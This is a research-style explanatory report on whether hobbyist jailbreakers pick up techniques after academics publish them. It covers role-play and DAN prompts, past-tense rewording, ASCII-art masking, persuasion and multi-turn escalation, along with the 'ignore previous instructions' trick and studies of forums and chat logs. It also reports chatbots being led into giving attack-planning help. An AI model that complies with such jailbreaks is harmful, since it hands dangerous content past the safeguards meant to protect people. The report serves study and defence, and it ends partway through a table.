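# Do hobbyists adopt jailbreak techniques after researchers publish them?

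## What is a jailbreak, and who makes and shares them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write plausible replies to what users type. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, traced the word to people who got round the restrictions on iPhones to add their own apps.

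Most jailbreaks rely on wording and need no programming. Business Standard's *Explained* lists common kinds such as asking the model to play a character who isn't bound by the usual rules, disguising the request with odd spellings or translation, and approaching a forbidden subject gradually over several exchanges. Researchers have named and published dozens of such techniques. Some involve putting a request into the past tense, drawing a sensitive word with text characters (ASCII art), or using the tactics people use to persuade one another.

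Journalists often describe prompt injection as jailbreaking, though it is a different attack. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes on someone else's behalf, such as a web page. The Greek newspaper article *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (To Vima, 2026) lists prompt injection as a way of jailbreaking. The two attacks overlap in method, but success figures for one don't apply to the other.

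### Refusal training and its gaps

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It comes after the model has learned from a large body of text. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds they prefer. If the judges prefer a polite refusal to weapon instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse. The judges disagree and make mistakes, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report, so the training signal is noisy.

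The larger problem is that refusal training can't cover every way to phrase a request. It teaches the model to withhold knowledge when a request resembles the training examples, but doesn't reliably erase that knowledge. The model learned to interpret strange phrasings from the far larger body of text it was trained on first, so it can understand a reworded request and fail to refuse it. Business Standard describes a second weakness, which is that role-play requests bring the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse some of them.

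A developer who learns of a jailbreak can add examples of it to the next round of training, which is why jailbreaks stop working over time. Metz described a role-play prompt that had worked on the original model behind ChatGPT but worked only occasionally on its successor, GPT-4. Retraining blocks the phrasings the developer knows about, but ones nobody has tried yet can still work.

Developers therefore also put separate safeguards around the model. An input filter screens the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter screens the answer before the user sees it. Companies can also suspend accounts. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audited several chatbots, found that Meta AI blocks harmful requests before the model can respond. It also found that ChatGPT's app was safer than OpenAI's API, the interface programmers use to reach its models. But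 the app was running a different model, so the auditors could not tell whether the app or the model explained the difference. A result that a researcher gets through the API may therefore not hold for a hobbyist using the app.

Davies, of the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every leading model could still be jailbroken, though the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported combining techniques from a set of more than 60 that were publicly documented, and running 1,500 of the resulting attacks against each of four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a risk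 area such as chemical weapons. It found 448 on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The zeros do not show that those two models are unbreakable, since FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got usable attack-planning information out of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each. The investigators did this in spring 2026, probably with earlier models. The FAR.AI result does suggest that how useful a published technique is to hobbyists now depends heavily on which chatbot they use.

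### Attack success rate

Researchers usually rate a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of test requests that get a harmful answer, as decided by a judge specified in the paper. Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful requests, rewords them all with the same technique, and sends each one once. If the judge marks 20 of the 100 answers as harmful, the attack success rate is 20%.

Suppose the tester now sends each of the 100 requests ten times and counts a success if any of the ten answers is harmful. If every request had a 20% chance of success on each try, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the attack success rate would rise to about 89%. If 20 of the requests succeeded every time and the other 80 never did, the rate would stay at 20%. Real results fall between these extremes, so the tester has to run the test to find the ten-try rate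 and can't calculate it from the one-try rate.

The result depends as much on the judge, which may be a person, a list of typical refusal phrases, or another language model with scoring instructions. Given the same 100 answers, a judge that counts every answer without a refusal phrase might mark 35 as harmful, while an expert who asks whether the instructions would work might mark eight.

It also helps to know how often the model answers the same requests without a jailbreak. If it answers 15 of 100 requests in plain wording, a technique that scores 20% adds very little. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point tested 27 models without jailbreaks, using one question and one answer, with no second attempt after a refusal. It told readers to treat every figure as a lower bound.

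Published numbers differ on all of these points. Help Net Security gives a prompt injection success rate of about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports prompt injection success rates from 2.3% to 94.3% "within 15 attacks", from tests by the company Gray Swan. FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks and reports what they cost to find, and Davies counts hours.

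The scores in papers also don't closely match what a hobbyist cares about. Someone who wants one particular answer and has all evening to get it may be happy with a technique that scores 10% in a paper but badly disappointed by one that scores 90% with a lenient judge.

### The hobbyists

A hobbyist jailbreaker makes or shares jailbreaks out of curiosity, for status or for personal use, not as paid research or for crime. An early and well-documented example is Alex Albert, who was a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington when Metz interviewed him in 2023. Early that year he set up a website, Jailbreak Chat, where he collected prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums, along with his own. Visitors could submit jailbreaks, try other people's, and vote on how well they worked. He also sent out a newsletter, which he said had several thousand followers. He told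 Metz that getting a refused question answered was "kind of like a video game".

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is the most careful study of motives. The researchers interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked language models into misbehaving. They started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included software engineers, professors, an artist, a student and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They did it mostly out of curiosity and for fun, and partly because they worried about the harm that badly tested models might do. Interviewees compared the work to magic or alchemy more readily than to engineering, because they often could not say why a prompt worked. PsyPost's summary of the study describes people who spent hours in a trance-like state, trying one prompt after another.

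Sharing was central to the activity. Interviewees took ideas from one another's prompts, modified them and posted the results. They were careful to give credit, and one who had written a popular collection of examples insisted that most of them were other people's. Inie and colleagues conclude that the activity is a team effort even without a formal team.

Inie and colleagues call the activity non-malicious, but they recruited people who shared their work openly, and they concede that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and before the papers on past-tense rephrasing, ASCII-art masking and persuasion existed. They therefore show how hobbyists learned from each other, but can't show whether hobbyists later learned from those papers.

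Later accounts describe other motives. David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San José, California, runs a group of nearly 9,000 jailbreakers who trade and discuss techniques, and To Vima quotes him describing his jailbreaking as a constant obsession. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, another Greek article, says that some members of such communities want safer models, while others are curious, resent the companies' filters, or have darker reasons. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) add a political motive in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*. Some social media users jailbreak automated accounts to resist them, which the researchers regard as a form of non-violent peace building.

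### Where they meet

For years, Reddit was the easiest place to watch hobbyists at work. In December 2025 it banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users, for breaking a rule that usually covers interference with the site. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news outlet, reported the ban and said that displaced users were filling up Discord servers, which are chat rooms that people join by invitation or link. X, formerly Twitter, announced terms of service that forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. PiunikaWeb interpreted the two changes as a coordinated effort by the big platforms, but offered little evidence beyond their timing. Hobbyists are much harder to study from outside on a Discord server than on a public Reddit forum, which anyone could search.

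In 2026, Open Measures, which tracks activity on fringe platforms, described how jailbreakers use the remaining sites. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people discover tactics on the anonymous message board 4chan and develop them together on Discord, while sellers operate on the messaging service Telegram. People use X to promote their work, with posts that link to the Discord servers. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, told IT Brew that his view of X was "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

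This scheme is plausible, but it covers hobbyists and criminals together, and Open Measures has a commercial interest in the subject. Its report *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* tells security teams that threats often grow for months on fringe sites before they surface elsewhere, and promotes the company's monitoring platform as the remedy. The part about Telegram has some outside support. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report*, from another security vendor, counted 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in one October, compared with 10,339 on Reddit and fewer on Discord and 4chan. But these posts advertise AI services of every sort in illicit communities, and one seller can post the same advert thousands of times, so the counts tell us little about hobbyists, who mostly give their prompts away.

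### The academics

Academics post most of their jailbreak papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before peer review. A typical paper names a technique, explains why it might work, and reports its attack success rate on several models. It often links to the code and test prompts so that other laboratories can repeat the experiment, but anyone can download them. Many academic techniques use a program to generate hundreds of jailbreaks, whereas the people Inie and colleagues interviewed wrote theirs by hand. Company researchers also publish techniques. In 2024, Microsoft described Crescendo, which works gradually over multiple messages.

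Hobbyists and researchers overlap. Eight of the 28 people in Inie and colleagues' sample reported having a doctorate, and some worked at Microsoft, Google or a university. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak much as a hobbyist would, to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. He had also hidden text on his own web page to mislead Bing's chatbot, a trick he first saw a Princeton professor use. Some hobbyists also move into research. Valen Tagliabue won HackAPrompt, a public contest in breaking AI models that drew 30,000 entrants in a year, and according to To Vima he spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on the limits of its model.

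Academics cite their sources, so it is easy to document what they have taken from hobbyists. Inie and colleagues describe two such studies. Liu and colleagues collected 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat and sorted them into ten patterns, and Schulhoff and colleagues turned the entries to HackAPrompt into a dataset. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than two million real conversations, some of them from dedicated jailbreaking communities. Two separate academic tools that appeared at about the same time even took their name, AutoDAN, from DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play prompt that ChatGPT users had passed around.

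Techniques that pass from researchers to hobbyists are harder to trace than those that pass the other way. A prompt posted on a Discord server has no reference list, and its author may have found the idea in a paper, a newspaper or someone else's post, or come up with it independently. Nobody appears to have tracked a named technique from its paper into the forums and counted the people who learned it that way, so whether hobbyists adopt what researchers publish is still an open question.

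## How could a technique pass from a paper to hobbyists, and what would show that it had?

Few chatbot users read jailbreak papers, so a published technique would normally reach them through other people. It might go to a social media post, then to a news article, a forum thread, and a collection of prompts or a ready-made tool, though some techniques will skip steps. People shorten the technique as they pass it on, which can make it less effective and usually makes it harder to trace.

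### From the paper to the chat window

A jailbreak paper usually contains both an idea and the materials for carrying it out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops tests for AI, lists the materials as exact prompts, reusable templates, automation code, procedures for transforming requests, and detailed settings, and treats the general reason an attack works separately. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave readers both the idea and the materials. They posted the paper on 16 July 2024 and made their code and jailbreak records public.

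Authors often announce a paper with a short thread on X, and accounts with large followings pass it on. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024) examines two such accounts, which had shared 9,171 and 1,273 papers. A thread has room for the main result and a screenshot or two, but not for much about how the researchers tested it. It isn't clear how much these posts widen a paper's audience. Some early research found that sharing on social media predicted more citations, while randomised trials found no significant effect. Citations come from other researchers, so they don't show whether hobbyists saw the posts.

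Bloggers sometimes take a technique directly from a paper. On 27 July 2023 the programmer Simon Willison linked to new research on using a program to generate jailbreaks made of odd characters. Willison (2023) tried one of these strings on ChatGPT and reported that it worked. This is a clear case of uptake, but it involves only one person trying one string.

News articles and summaries tend to leave out details. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that GPT-4o answered 1% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and 88% when they allowed 20 past-tense rewordings of each request. The reporter of The Decoder's *Researchers uncover an all-too-easy trick to bypass LLM safeguards* mentioned the 20 attempts but not that another language model had judged the answers. DAIR.AI's summary of the paper wrongly attributes the rise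 to "direct requests", which produced the 1%. *Past Tense Reformulation*, an undated page in the chatbot tips collection Claude Tips & Tricks, gives both percentages but mentions neither the 20 attempts nor the judge, so its readers would expect the trick to work the first time on nearly nine requests in ten.

Reporters also copy from each other. PC Gamer's *Researchers have developed yet another way to fool AI chatbots* credits Tom's Hardware for its account of the ASCII-art paper. PC Gamer says most chatbots check requests against a set of banned words and prompts, which is a poor description of refusal training.

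When news of a technique reaches a forum, people may discuss little beyond the headline. On Lemmy, a network of discussion forums similar to Reddit, the user catculation posted the Ars Technica article on the same research under its original headline, *ASCII art elicits harmful responses from 5 major AI chatbots*. The post linked to the article, not the paper, and drew about 35 comments. One commenter brought up hammer manufacturers in an argument about who is to blame for misuse. On another server's copy of the thread, someone joked that drawing ASCII art had prepared them for the AI revolution. A blog post with the same headline summarizes the method in one sentence and compares it to a magic spell. A reader could get the basic idea from that post but would have to work out everything else.

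Collections and tools let people use jailbreaks that others wrote. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Families of similar prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. Some users then combined a jailbreak with a model and released the two as a service. One source of prompts was AIPRM, a browser extension with a million users that let people run ready-written prompts inside ChatGPT, and 25 of its prompts were jailbreaks. Because the study followed prompts that users shared, such as DAN, it measured how long prompts took to get from forums to websites, not how long techniques took to get from papers to forums.

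Security companies turn research into tools too. 0DIN (2025), a programme Mozilla founded to reward people who report flaws in AI models, advertises a scanner with more than 400 ready-made attacks taken from bug reports and security research. It offers the scanner to organisations that want to test their own models.

The last people to pick up a technique may not know that a paper about it exists. Day and colleagues describe ordinary social media users telling suspected bots to disregard their earlier instructions, to try to expose them. The technique fits in one line, which has obviously helped it spread, but its popularity doesn't show whether those users got it, directly or indirectly, from researchers.

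### What helps a technique travel

People can summarize a one-sentence technique without losing much of it. "Put the question in the past tense" is nearly the complete method, so a reader can try it after seeing only a headline. Willison, by contrast, had to copy his string exactly, because nobody could reconstruct it from a description.

A technique can also reach hobbyists more easily if it needs no code. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) concludes that trial and error, prompts shared in online communities and simple changes of wording are enough to get past many safeguards. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that people with limited technical backgrounds could write effective jailbreaks. The participants already knew the basics of using language models, so they were closer to hobbyists than to the general public.

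The technique then has to work in a consumer chat window. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a second language model to write their rewordings, so making 20 attempts per request took little effort. A hobbyist can type 20 rewordings by hand, but may lose patience or have their account suspended. The app may also have filters that the researchers did not encounter.

Techniques have a harder time surviving the next model update. Mark Riedl, the Georgia Tech professor, told Fortune (2023) to expect a race in which some jailbreaks stop working and people find new ones. Shen and colleagues measured the effect of one update. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts they tested had attack success rates below 10%. But the update was much less effective against reworded prompts. When the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the attack success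 rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. An idea that people can easily rephrase should outlast any particular prompt. Such ideas are also the hardest to trace, because each person words them differently.

People are more likely to copy something they have seen work. The best evidence comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and attacked other players' accounts. Players could read every attack against them in full and see whether it had succeeded. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, found that within a week players had reused 10.0% of the attacks that beat them, compared with 0.72% of those that failed. Some failed attacks produced a reply that began with "access granted" but then carried on, which the game didn't count as a success, and players reused only 1.0% of these.

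Players used prompt injection against 2023 models to win virtual money, and the game gave each player a tested copy of the attack. But someone who reads about a jailbreak in a paper sees an average score for other people's requests, and has to try the jailbreak to find out whether it works on their own. Reuse was also concentrated among players who already attacked others often. If hobbyists behave the same way, a paper would mostly give new techniques to people who already jailbreak models.

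### Uptake, prior circulation and rediscovery

Suppose a hobbyist posts a prompt that uses a technique one month after a paper describes it. The hobbyist may have learned the technique from the paper or its press coverage, directly or through other people, which is uptake. Hobbyists may have been using or discussing the technique before the paper came out, which is prior circulation. Or the hobbyist may have found it without learning it from anyone, which is independent rediscovery.

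More than one of these explanations can be true of the same technique. Ten people might use it quietly for a year before a newspaper introduces it to a hundred more. Most users would then have learned the technique from the newspaper, even though it didn't originate there.

*A Poem Is All You Need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case of rediscovery. Its author was trying out jailbreak ideas found online on Meta's free WhatsApp chatbot, but didn't want to bother with the ones that needed elaborate deception, coded words or strange strings of symbols. This led to a much simpler jailbreak in ordinary English, with a little misspelling. The author later learned that Meta's researchers had already described a variant in their paper on Llama 3, the family of models behind the chatbot.

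The post's author had been reading about other jailbreaks and may have taken part of the idea from them, and we have only the author's word for the order of events. But the case shows how easily an outsider could get the history wrong. The post appeared in September 2024, after Meta's paper, and cites it, so without the author's account it would look exactly like uptake.

### Four tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A researcher counts how often people used the technique before publication and looks for a rise afterwards. The baseline has to go back far enough and include the places where hobbyists try things first, which are often private. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it collected first appeared on Discord. Shen and colleagues found that one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because Discord users had asked each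 other to keep it off public sites. At that speed, a technique shared on Discord on 10 January would reach Reddit around 1 June. If a paper on it came out in May, anyone watching only Reddit would think hobbyists had learned it from the paper.

Events other than a paper's publication can increase hobbyists' use of a technique. A new model may bring in thousands of new users, or an update may block popular older techniques and send people looking for alternatives.

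Distinctive wording gives better evidence of a connection. If a forum prompt repeats an unusual phrase from a paper, or even its typing mistake, the writer probably didn't invent it independently. In Tensor Trust, 64% of reused attacks matched the received text exactly, and the rest differed only in capitals or spacing. Chen and colleagues counted rewritten versions separately. Comparing wording works badly for simple techniques, because two people who independently put the same question into the past tense will write much the same sentence. It also misses people who learned from a retelling. The Claude Tips & Tricks page credits the paper but changes the wording of its example, so a prompt copied from that page wouldn't match the original.

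A match also doesn't show who copied whom. Academics have taken prompts from Jailbreak Chat and other public collections, so a phrase that appears in both a paper and a forum may have started on the forum. The first person recorded using a text may not have written it. Even with logs of every attack in the game, Chen and colleagues couldn't establish where players had got the texts used in 13.8% of successful attacks. Other players had used those texts earlier, but there was no record of the attackers receiving them.

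An explicit link or credit shows that someone knew about the paper, but not that they kept using the technique. Eight days after the past-tense paper appeared, Pedamallu, a college student writing for a tutoring company's website, tried the method on two questions. She wrote in *A Simple Trick To Jailbreak LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) that anyone could do it. This counts as uptake because she learned the technique from the research and used it, but she was testing a news story. The LessWrong author's citation would wrongly suggest that the jailbreak came from Meta's paper, which the author found only after finding the jailbreak.

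A technique may have come from a paper even if the hobbyist using it doesn't credit one. Someone who picked it up from a forum post would naturally credit the poster, even if the poster had taken it from a paper.

The most informative test compares the published technique with similar ones that nobody has published. If both become more popular at the same rate, the paper probably wasn't the cause. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison. For each attack a player received, they chose up to five others that people had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours but that never reached that player. Within a week, players used 1.45% of the attacks they had received and 0.03% of the others. The researchers also found no sign that players picked up the same attacker's other texts, as they might if the two were swapping tricks outside the game.

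Even with such good records, the estimated difference across all received attacks ranged from 2.06 percentage points down to 0.46, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. A comparison between jailbreak techniques would be much rougher. Researchers tend to publish techniques that work well, and those might have spread without publication. A paper may also lead people to try related techniques, which would increase use in the comparison group and hide some of the paper's effect.

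### Counting forum posts

Counting how often people mention a technique is easy to automate, but mentions are a poor guide to use. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) searched 66,224 posts from two Reddit forums for five terms connected with jailbreaks and prompt injection, and most of the hits were about DAN. Shen and colleagues collected 1,602 posts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum devoted to sharing jailbreaks, and extracted only 225 jailbreak prompts. Much of the forum was conversation, although their method will also have missed some prompts because it relied on people posting them in a standard format.

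In an invented example, a paper on a simple rewording technique comes out on 1 June and gets wide press coverage. A researcher reads every post on a jailbreak forum from the four weeks before and the four weeks after, and sorts the ones that mention the technique.

| | Four weeks before | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| All posts on the forum | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Posts that mention the technique | 10 | 120 |
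| – share or discuss the news | 0 | 83 |
| – joke, or argue about AI companies | 0 | 19 |
| – ask whether it works | 2 | 8 |
| – share a prompt that uses it, or report trying it | 8 | 10 |

Mentions rise from 10 to 120 after the paper appears. The forum also grows, from 4,000 posts to 5,000, but mentions per thousand posts still rise nearly tenfold, from 2.5 to 24. Posts that show someone using the technique go from 8 to 10, which is two per thousand in both periods. The whole increase in the rate of mentions therefore comes from people talking about the news, not from wider use. The eight earlier posts also show that some hobbyists had the technique before the paper appeared.

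The researcher then checks a similar technique that nobody has published, and finds 12 posts using it before 1 June and 15 after. That is three per thousand posts in both periods, so nothing else seems to have changed how much people use such techniques. If only 6 posts had used it after 1 June, the researcher might conclude instead that a model update had made rewording less effective in general, and that the published technique held steady only because the paper brought in new users.

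The numbers are also so small that chance alone could easily move a count of ten up or down by three, so the researcher can't rule out a modest increase in use. Some people may have learned from the paper even if the total held steady. If four of the ten later posts repeat the paper's distinctive wording, the people who wrote them probably got the technique from it, while some of the earlier users had stopped posting. The table would also leave out anyone who read the news, tried the technique at home and never wrote about it.

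## What do records of real use show about the techniques people choose?

Nobody appears to have counted how often people used a jailbreak technique before and after researchers published it. But several research groups have collected jailbreaks, some from the forums and websites where people post them and others from logs of chatbot conversations. People post the prompts they think are worth sharing, while logs also include failed and half-hearted attempts. Most of these researchers wanted to improve defences, and few recorded both which technique a prompt used and when someone used it.

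### What people post

In the broadest survey of shared jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way. Three reviewers who checked a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost completely on which were jailbreaks.

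The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared just one. Only 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active user, on Discord, posted 36 over about eight months and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. A paper could therefore change what appears on forums even if only a few of these regulars read it.

Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording to see which approaches were popular. They found 131 families, 11 of which had at least nine prompts. The DAN family of role-play prompts was the earliest and most widespread. Prompts in other large families made false claims about the model's settings, placed the request in a fictional world, or asked for two contrasting answers. The average jailbreak was one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt. The most popular jailbreaks of 2023 were long scripts that people could reuse for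 different requests.

This way of grouping prompts could miss the uptake of some techniques. The researchers measured similarity by how many characters must change to turn one prompt into another, which works well for scripts that people copy and edit. It would not work for past-tense rephrasing, because prompts that rephrase different requests share hardly any text. If the study had run into late 2024, it could have split a popular rewording technique across dozens of families too small to notice.

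Shen and colleagues also saw sharing move to websites, which supplied more than three quarters of new jailbreaks from September 2023. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) later relabelled 2,674 entries from the same collection. It excluded 1,036 long role-play scenarios, all from the website FlowGPT, because each served a single purpose, often to produce explicit fiction. Further manual checks left 938 universal jailbreaks. Some of the apparent move to websites may therefore reflect growing interest in explicit role-play rather than a change in where hobbyists posted universal jailbreaks.

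The best source for 2025 is *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025). Between January and May of that year, the researchers' software searched Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub for 127 terms, and a language model then classified each post as relevant or not. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 198 items.

The most common approach varied by site. On Discord, 52% of the 85 items used psychological tactics; on Reddit, 48% of the 62 items used role-play; and on GitHub, two thirds of the 36 items were technical. Gasmi and colleagues give only the leading type for each site, which leaves out about half the collection, so we can't work out which approach was most common overall. The GitHub figure is also hard to interpret because the software searched there for security research and demonstrations of attacks. Some of the technical items may therefore be researchers'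 own code, which wouldn't be evidence of what hobbyists do.

### Psychological and technical jailbreaks

*PrompTrend* mainly claims that psychological jailbreaks work better than technical ones. This result comes from an experiment and does not show which techniques people chose. The researchers altered each collected prompt in 71 ways and sent the altered versions to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The most effective alteration, emotional manipulation, succeeded 4.9% of the time. Rewriting the prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, succeeded 2.7% of the time, and a simpler letter-swapping code succeeded 1.2% of the time.

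Overall, 2.0% of the tests produced a clearly harmful answer, with rates ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Hobbyists may have succeeded much more often with the same prompts, because the average covers all 71 alterations, some of which probably ruined prompts that had worked in their original form. The judging was also strict. Another 44.9% of answers were ambiguous or partly compliant, and a more lenient judge would have counted some of those as successes.

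Gasmi and colleagues also seem to have counted reposted prompts more than once. Testing 198 items in 71 versions on nine models takes about 126,500 tests, but they report 199,368 and attribute the extra ones to retries after technical failures. However, 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of items they had before removing duplicates, so they probably tested the duplicates too. This probably doesn't overturn the ranking of psychological over technical alterations, but it makes the exact percentages less trustworthy.

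### What people type

Much of the evidence about what people type comes from two large public logs. Researchers collected WildChat by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations with them. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with various chatbots. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a search of both logs for jailbreak tactics.

The researchers started with single-exchange conversations in which OpenAI's moderation software had flagged either the prompt or the answer. Many of the prompts were harmful requests in plain wording. To remove these, the researchers sent every prompt to a model with light refusal training, expecting it to refuse plain requests but answer disguised ones. They kept the 16,854 prompts that got a harmful answer. They read about 200 of them and listed 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 label the whole set and name any new tactics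 it found. GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt, which the researchers merged into 5,688 groups.

People whom nobody had asked to jailbreak a model combined changes of style, format, genre and context. Researchers had not systematically described some of their tactics, such as putting a content warning before the harmful material or presenting it as humour. The study is good evidence that people come up with jailbreak tactics before academics write about them, though it doesn't show that this happened with any particular tactic in a later paper.

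The researchers also had GPT-4 label 398 prompts made with the persuasion paper's method. These contained about four tactics each, compared with six in the real prompts, and produced 118 groups. Both collections yielded roughly one group for every three prompts, even though the collection of real prompts was 42 times larger. Repeats normally build up as a collection grows, which lowers this ratio, so users as a whole probably drew on a wider range of tactics than the persuasion method produced.

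Six tactics in an average message seems a lot, and GPT-4 may have found some because it had instructions to look for them. The researchers left out longer conversations, which excluded jailbreaks that build up over several messages. They also missed disguised requests when the moderation software flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. They pooled prompts from different months, so their results can't show whether a tactic became more common.

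*JailbreakHunter* (2024) presents a tool that can handle longer conversations. It plots logged conversations next to previously reported jailbreak prompts so an analyst can see which ones are alike. One expert who tried it found a conversation that looked unlike the reported jailbreaks, in which the software flagged ChatGPT's answers as malicious from the sixth exchange onwards. Another conversation resembled a known role-play prompt. The researchers tested whether the tool helps analysts and did not count techniques, but someone could load it with prompts from published papers to look for uptake.

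Contests show what people choose when they are told to attack a model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classifies the techniques participants used in a nine-task jailbreak challenge. When participants used only one technique, it was most often placing the request in a harmless-looking context (51 times), followed by word-level tricks (41) and gradual escalation (36). Most attempts combined several techniques. DAN-style role-play, by then an old approach, still succeeded at least once on every task where someone tried it. But contestants don't risk losing their accounts, and the organisers choose the tasks, so hobbyists at home may well choose different techniques.

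### A simulation based on votes

Alex Albert's website, Jailbreak Chat, publicly recorded visitors' votes on jailbreaks but not which ones they used. Piet and colleagues simulated that use to get realistic data for training software to detect jailbreaks. They used 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023 to track votes for 76 jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues then imagined two kinds of user. Novices choose a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and experienced users with a probability proportional to how fast its net votes are rising. Suppose the site lists three jailbreaks that have 600, 300 and 100 net votes and are gaining 2, 6 and 12 a day. A novice picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an experienced user with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. With equal numbers of each kind of user, the three jailbreaks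 get 35%, 30% and 35% of the picks. They drew ten such picks for every day, about 3,000 in total.

No hobbyist made any of these choices. The equal split between novices and experienced users is an assumption, and so is the idea that votes reflect use. Someone might vote for a jailbreak because it is funny and never try it again.

The simulation's dates are also partly artificial, because each jailbreak first appears on the day its votes peaked, which may be long after someone posted it. Shen and colleagues found that the site stopped updating after May 2023, so a jailbreak that seems to appear in the autumn could be several months old.

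Piet and colleagues also trained a detector on the first month of their data. Over the full period, the data included about 900 real prompts from forums and websites along with the simulated picks. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They concluded that universal jailbreaks change slowly. This is plausible, but drawing thousands of picks from the same 76 texts will make change look slower than it was. They also left out jailbreaks that researchers generate by computer, reasoning that these are less common and need expertise, so the study can't show whether hobbyists ever adopted those techniques.

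### Counting jailbreaks by toxicity

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used by far the largest collection, with 2,224,629 conversations from six datasets. These included WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations shared on the website ShareGPT, and two events at the hacker convention DEF CON where participants attacked AI models. The researchers measured features such as length, range of vocabulary and predictability of the text in a sample of 103,981 conversations to find out whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations.

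Successful jailbreaks differed very little from ordinary conversations. The measure used, Cliff's delta, is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, minus the probability that it scores lower. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20, which means the jailbreak would be longer 60% of the time, ignoring ties. The average delta across all the comparisons was 0.016, so the chances of scoring higher or lower were nearly equal.

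This does not necessarily contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks are one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. They studied scripts that people had polished and posted for others to use, whereas Creo and colleagues studied whatever people typed. The two groups also defined "jailbreak" differently.

Creo and colleagues used toxicity to pick out jailbreaks automatically from over two million conversations. Software scored the text from 0 to 1 for abusive or offensive language, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side was toxic, and as a successful one if the chatbot's side was toxic too. They counted all other conversations as normal. This produced 73,941 failed jailbreaks and 36,288 successful ones.

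Some invented examples show how this rule can go wrong.

| What happens | User's text | Chatbot's text | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user insults the chatbot and gets a polite reply | Toxic | Not toxic | Failed jailbreak |
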